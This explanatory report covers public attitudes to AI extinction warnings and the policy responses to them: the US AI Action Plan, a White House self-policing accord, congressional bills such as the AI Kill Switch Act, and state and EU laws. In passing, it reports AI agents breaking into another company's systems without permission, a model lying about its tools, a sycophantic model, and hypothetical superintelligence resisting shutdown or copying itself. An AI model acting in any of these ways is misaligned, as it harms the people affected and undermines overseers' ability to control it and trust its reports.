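The experiments measured people's concern, though, and concern about one risk need not reduce concern about another. A participant can rate both killer AI and biased hiring software at 9 out of 10. A newspaper with room for one AI story on its front page has to choose between them, as does a foundation with one grant to give. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but says that questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain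 open. The effect of reading a few headlines may also differ from that of hearing such warnings for years.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot easily connect the end of humanity to their own lives. They say concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, and report that a test of messages on 1,063 people supported this.

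The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, so they have a practical interest in persuasion. That doesn't make their result wrong, and it fits with polls in which extinction ranks low. But the test measured how persuasive the messages were, which is useful for campaigning but isn't evidence about whether AI could cause extinction.

Neither study isolated the effect of telling people that developers do not fully understand their models. The effect is hard to guess because some people might become more alarmed, while others might trust a company more for being frank. People might also react differently if they heard it from Amodei than from a university professor.

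An experiment could find out by giving similar groups the same article with and without the admission, and varying who makes it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share who would hold an opinion without the admission, and d is the change researchers want to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If half the public already wanted a pause and the admission raised that share by 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group. Hoes and Gilardi recruited enough people across their experiments for six such groups.

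### Suspicion of companies' motives

Some people think AI companies issue warnings out of self-interest. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may impress investors, and the company may also hope for rules that suit it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, made the second accusation in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* in 2023. She said OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation, for example by limiting them to models above some threshold, so that the rules would not cover the products it was already selling.

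The accusation fits a company's chief executive better than someone like Coxon, who had resigned. It also doesn't change the evidence, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company even if OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack to look responsible.

No poll described here asked whether people think the warnings are sincere. The closest evidence is about why people think companies encourage AI use. In a CBS News/YouGov (2026) poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and to replace human workers, according to CBS News. YouGov separately used an AI interviewer to hold open conversations about AI, and 32% of participants talked about corporate responsibility, a theme that included profit motives and whether companies explain their systems clearly.

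Someone who thinks AI companies want power could dismiss their warnings as advertising, or could take the warnings seriously and conclude that reckless people are building something dangerous. The Quinnipiac results show that the second view, or something like it, is common. Of the adults surveyed, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders, so at least 47% must have given both answers (73 + 74 − 100).

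### What the answers may mean for votes

In the Politico survey, 17% of respondents said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. If they all meant it literally, about one American adult in six would have little reason to plan for a distant future. Some surely did mean it, but others may have chosen the strongest available answer to express dislike of AI, since doing so had no consequences for them. The percentage alone doesn't show how many respondents were in each group.

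Policy questions have a similar weakness. When Quinnipiac asked about safety standards, it did mention a drawback, slower AI development, but many people would welcome that. Support might be lower if the stated drawback were higher taxes or a delay to a new medicine.

Voters who care about AI may also not know whom to vote for. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either major party would handle AI better than the other, although 67% disapprove of how President Trump has handled it. The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 will also be hard to interpret because data centres have become an issue in several major races. A vote for a candidate who promises to restrain AI companies may be a vote against noise from a nearby data centre.

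## How policymakers have responded

Officials can accept that developers do not fully understand their models without believing that AI might cause human extinction. They can also pass laws about AI without accepting either claim. For example, a senator might want companies to report break-ins by their models simply because break-ins are expensive.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States and consists of plans, bills and public statements. It shows what officials were willing to say or sponsor, which may differ from what they privately think.

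### A plan to study models that developers cannot explain

In July 2025, President Donald Trump's administration published a plan aimed mainly at keeping the United States ahead of other countries in AI, partly by removing regulations. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also acknowledges, much as Amodei had three months earlier, that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood". It says that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this can make the model's behaviour hard to predict.

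The plan recommends that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, start a programme on interpretability, controlling AI and protecting models from attack. It would make these subjects priorities in the government's next research strategy. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security weaknesses, and more research on how to evaluate models.

The plan gives a practical reason for this research. If nobody can predict what a model will do, it is hard to use the model in defence or other work where lives are at stake, and an army might refuse to rely on it. This is a good reason for the research whether or not one believes that AI could cause human extinction.

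The plan ties prediction to explanation more closely than the evidence supports, at least for known faults. For example, OpenAI predicted how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools but did not explain why it lied.

The plan's introduction, reprinted with researchers' comments in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, praises a section on testing models for threats to national security, including cyberattacks. An Insurance Journal opinion article, *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), criticises the plan for leaving out AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, the kind that Coxon and Yudkowsky fear.

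The White House therefore accepted the premise about poor understanding but drew a much milder conclusion from it than they do. The plan mainly recommends tasks for federal agencies, so it does not require any developer to explain a model.

### Trump's answer to the warnings of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. According to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), he worried that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, which would be a disaster, but a much smaller one than extinction.

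Trump told reporters the next day that the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). Later that day he called the safety concerns a hoax and compared them to the allegations behind his first-term impeachments (Schwartz, *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*, 2026).

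In one of these posts, Trump addressed the extinction claim directly, dismissing fears of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity", according to a news story excerpt that a reader posted on the website Drudge Retort (Corky (2026), in *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI*). The exact words come from a second-hand source, though Schwartz's report supports the gist.

None of these remarks contradicts the Action Plan's passage on poor understanding. Trump argued instead that the government already has criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that limits would help China. The argument about China concerns the drawbacks of slowing down and doesn't show that the danger is small. If a superintelligence killed everyone, it would not matter which country had built it. But if the United States slowed down and China did not, Americans might face the same danger with less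 influence over it. Amodei and Altman both called for international coordination, which would address this problem if other countries agreed to it and kept their word.

Other senior figures were less dismissive but also opposed new limits. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States and that he wanted companies to take the lead on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote. He also accused the companies of pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, when they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

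Sacks's remark points to a practical difficulty for any government, which depends on companies for evidence about unreleased models, including evidence that might justify restricting them. A company can slow down on its own without convincing anyone else, but a regulator would need to see the test results.

The administration had already taken a small step in that direction in June 2026, when Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government examines advanced models before their public release. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks he was reacting to the risk of cyberattacks (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). If so, he was responding to a specific danger and did not need to accept the extinction claim to do so.

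### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Later that day he signed a one-page agreement with leaders of six companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists them as Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI.

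Each company agreed to four steps:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator check the same things from outside.
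4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and ensure that the company acts on them.

The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), gives its purpose as making sure that the companies' technology "behaves as intended". The signatories therefore agreed that companies need to guard against models that behave in unintended ways. President Trump, who signed the accord, had called safety fears a hoax two weeks earlier. The four steps do not mention extinction, and none of them involves a company explaining how its models work.

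An auditor under the accord would examine a company's procedures. If a monitoring system detected that an agent had opened a forbidden connection, the auditor could check that the system raised an alert, that somebody read it and that the company stopped the agent. The company could pass this audit without knowing why the agent opened the connection. Checking the company's response is sensible, because OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after an alert in June.

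The accord does not create a common auditor or specify how to test a model, and it leaves the companies to develop standards together, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This matters because an audit's results can vary greatly with the method used. In AuditBench, the same AI investigator did far better with some tools than with others. A reassuring audit therefore means little unless the public also learns what the auditor tried and how often that method finds known faults.

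Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, some of the steps may later become law. On the day he signed the accord, Amodei told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that discussions about how to deal with them were continuing.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. This could cause confusion, because researchers use "super intelligence" to mean AI that does not exist yet. For example, an official who promises to promote super intelligence might be referring to a chatbot that helps people apply for passports.

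On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, the force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the beginning of February 2027.

### Extinction warnings in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, arranged a private briefing on 16 September so that people who fear that AI could cause human extinction could make their case directly to senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) names the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

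Hinton said lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which cites NBC News. He called the attack a "little Chernobyl" and said AI would get out of control unless people slowed it down.

Hinton's one-year deadline for Congress to act changed slightly as the story spread. A Turkish report, Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, puts the phrase about a year straight after his remarks on when superintelligence will arrive, so he seems to be predicting that it will exist within a year. Someone could reasonably think that Congress must act within a year even if superintelligence is five years away, since laws and safety research both take time.

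Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House, responded to the attack by comparing it to science fiction and insisting that people must control AI, not the other way round. Lieu's comment implies that losing control is a real problem, but someone can believe that without expecting everyone to die. For example, a company could lose control of its agents for a weekend and spend a month repairing the damage. Sanders reported growing urgency among members of Congress.

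Congress passed no AI safety law before the November elections. On the day of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying. Among them, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

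This is weak evidence that legislators rejected the warnings. Congress had only days left before it recessed for the campaign, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cites Trump's opposition and a lack of consensus. Members also disagreed about the remedy (Nix, 2026, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*), so two senators who both fear a catastrophe may still vote against each other's bills.

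### A bill that would ban superintelligence

Sanders's own proposal comes closest to acting on the extinction claim. In September, he and House Democrat Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

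The bill has to define superintelligence, which nobody has built. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

Developers can test for these abilities, so a regulator could apply the definition without understanding a model's internal computation. But AI systems are already close to having some of them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission in July, and AI already helps with AI research. If a system needed only one or two of these abilities to qualify, the ban might cover models well below human ability in other areas. If it needed all of them, a developer could try to avoid the ban by arguing that its model lacked one.

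The limit on training operations is easier to apply because a developer can count them in advance. But it is a crude measure of danger, because the count does not directly show whether the model will deceive people or can explain how to make a weapon. A developer might also use better data or a better design to train a dangerous model with 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the limit.

Sanders returned to the subject after the elections. In early December he told the Senate that it was "insane" to continue building a technology that many experts say people cannot control, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His argument starts from the same lack of control and understanding that the Action Plan describes. The Action Plan proposes research in response, while Sanders proposes a ban, and the case for a ban also depends on the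 later premises of the extinction argument.

### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters described AI and data centres as a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring. That figure combines two issues that lead to very different laws. Landes reports that voters also passed about 33 local measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring puts the total at over 40), mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A vote against a local data centre does not show what the voter thinks about whether developers can explain their models.

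The first vote after the elections followed the same pattern. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protection for consumers from the electricity costs of data centres. The bills on the safety of models had not got nearly so far. These are some of the main ones:

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments; let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
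| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down; let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal safety agency exists |

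Three of these four have a Republican sponsor, and supporting those three does not require believing that AI could kill everyone. The Hawley and Murphy bill would apply even if AI agents never did anything worse than steal passwords. A victim could seek damages for the break-in without anyone having to explain the agent's behaviour.

The FRONTIER Act would give the government its strongest power when a risk is both catastrophic and imminent, but it could be difficult to establish in time that a risk meets both conditions. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended, so a Commerce Secretary who relied on OpenAI for information could not have stopped it. The bill's requirements for incident reports and audits might give earlier warning, since OpenAI had warning signs in May and June that it could have reported.

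A shutdown order also works only if people can shut the system down. OpenAI was able to shut down the main model in the attack. The AI Kill Switch Act would ensure that developers keep this ability, which is useful for current systems. The ability would be less useful against the kind of superintelligence that AI Futures describes, which might resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere first.

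By November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors. They and Obernolte make up less than 3% of the 435 voting members of the House. Actual support may be much higher, because many members support bills they have not sponsored, but this is still few sponsors for a bill that both parties could accept.

Some Democrats want to go further. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, would ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable systems. After the elections, Yassamin Ansari, a House member from Arizona, called for a pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

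AP found no clear consensus in December about which ideas could become law. Members of Congress had not agreed on whether federal rules should replace state ones, or whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for proposals that fit the framework the White House published in March 2026. That framework asks Congress to protect children and intellectual property, stop electricity costs from surging, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these aims has much to do with whether developers understand their models.

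Trump can also veto any bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects this to block heavy regulation and welcomes that outcome. It fears that a president with broad power to shut down models might use that power against companies whose products he dislikes. It therefore wants a clear threshold for government action and a requirement that officials defend any shutdown before a judge.

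As an example of such a threshold, it cites a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below extinction, so legislators could vote for the bill even if they disagree about whether extinction is possible or how soon it might happen.

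### What existing laws ask developers to do

States have passed laws without waiting for Congress. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish their methods for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They do not have to hire an independent auditor.

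As proposed, New York's RAISE Act required developers to publish safety plans, disclose major incidents and halt a release if the system failed the company's own safety tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Moves to Block State AI Laws*. The governor signed an amended, less strict version in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A rule that relies on a company's own tests can only prevent problems that those tests detect. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so it could have obeyed such a rule and still released the model.

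Two other Californian proposals concern who should check AI companies' work. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems and would give developers of certified systems some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to register with the state. Registration could help people identify dishonest auditors, but it would not improve the methods auditors use to find hidden faults.

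In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that the federal government considers onerous. According to IBTimes UK, the order does not repeal any law, but the Justice Department may challenge some of them in court.

The European Union requires more testing than these American laws do. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code includes loss of human control among the risks they must assess and calls for outside evaluators in many cases.

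The code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any they have already built. This is closer to forecasting a new ability than to forecasting how often a chatbot will lie, and researchers have been much less successful at forecasting new abilities. The code does not require companies to forecast the rates of known faults and publish the forecast errors, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4.

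The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation in some circumstances. If a bank used a high-risk AI system to help decide on a loan, a rejected customer could ask what part the system played and what the main reasons for the decision were. The bank would have to answer, because the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system. It could answer by citing the customer's income and debts, without knowing anything about the model's activations.

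None of these laws requires a developer to explain a model's internal computation. Developers could not meet such a requirement for most behaviour with current methods. A company that had to explain every answer might submit the model's own stated reasons, and a regulator could easily mistake them for the real ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's stated method for addition is to carry the 1, but it computes sums differently.
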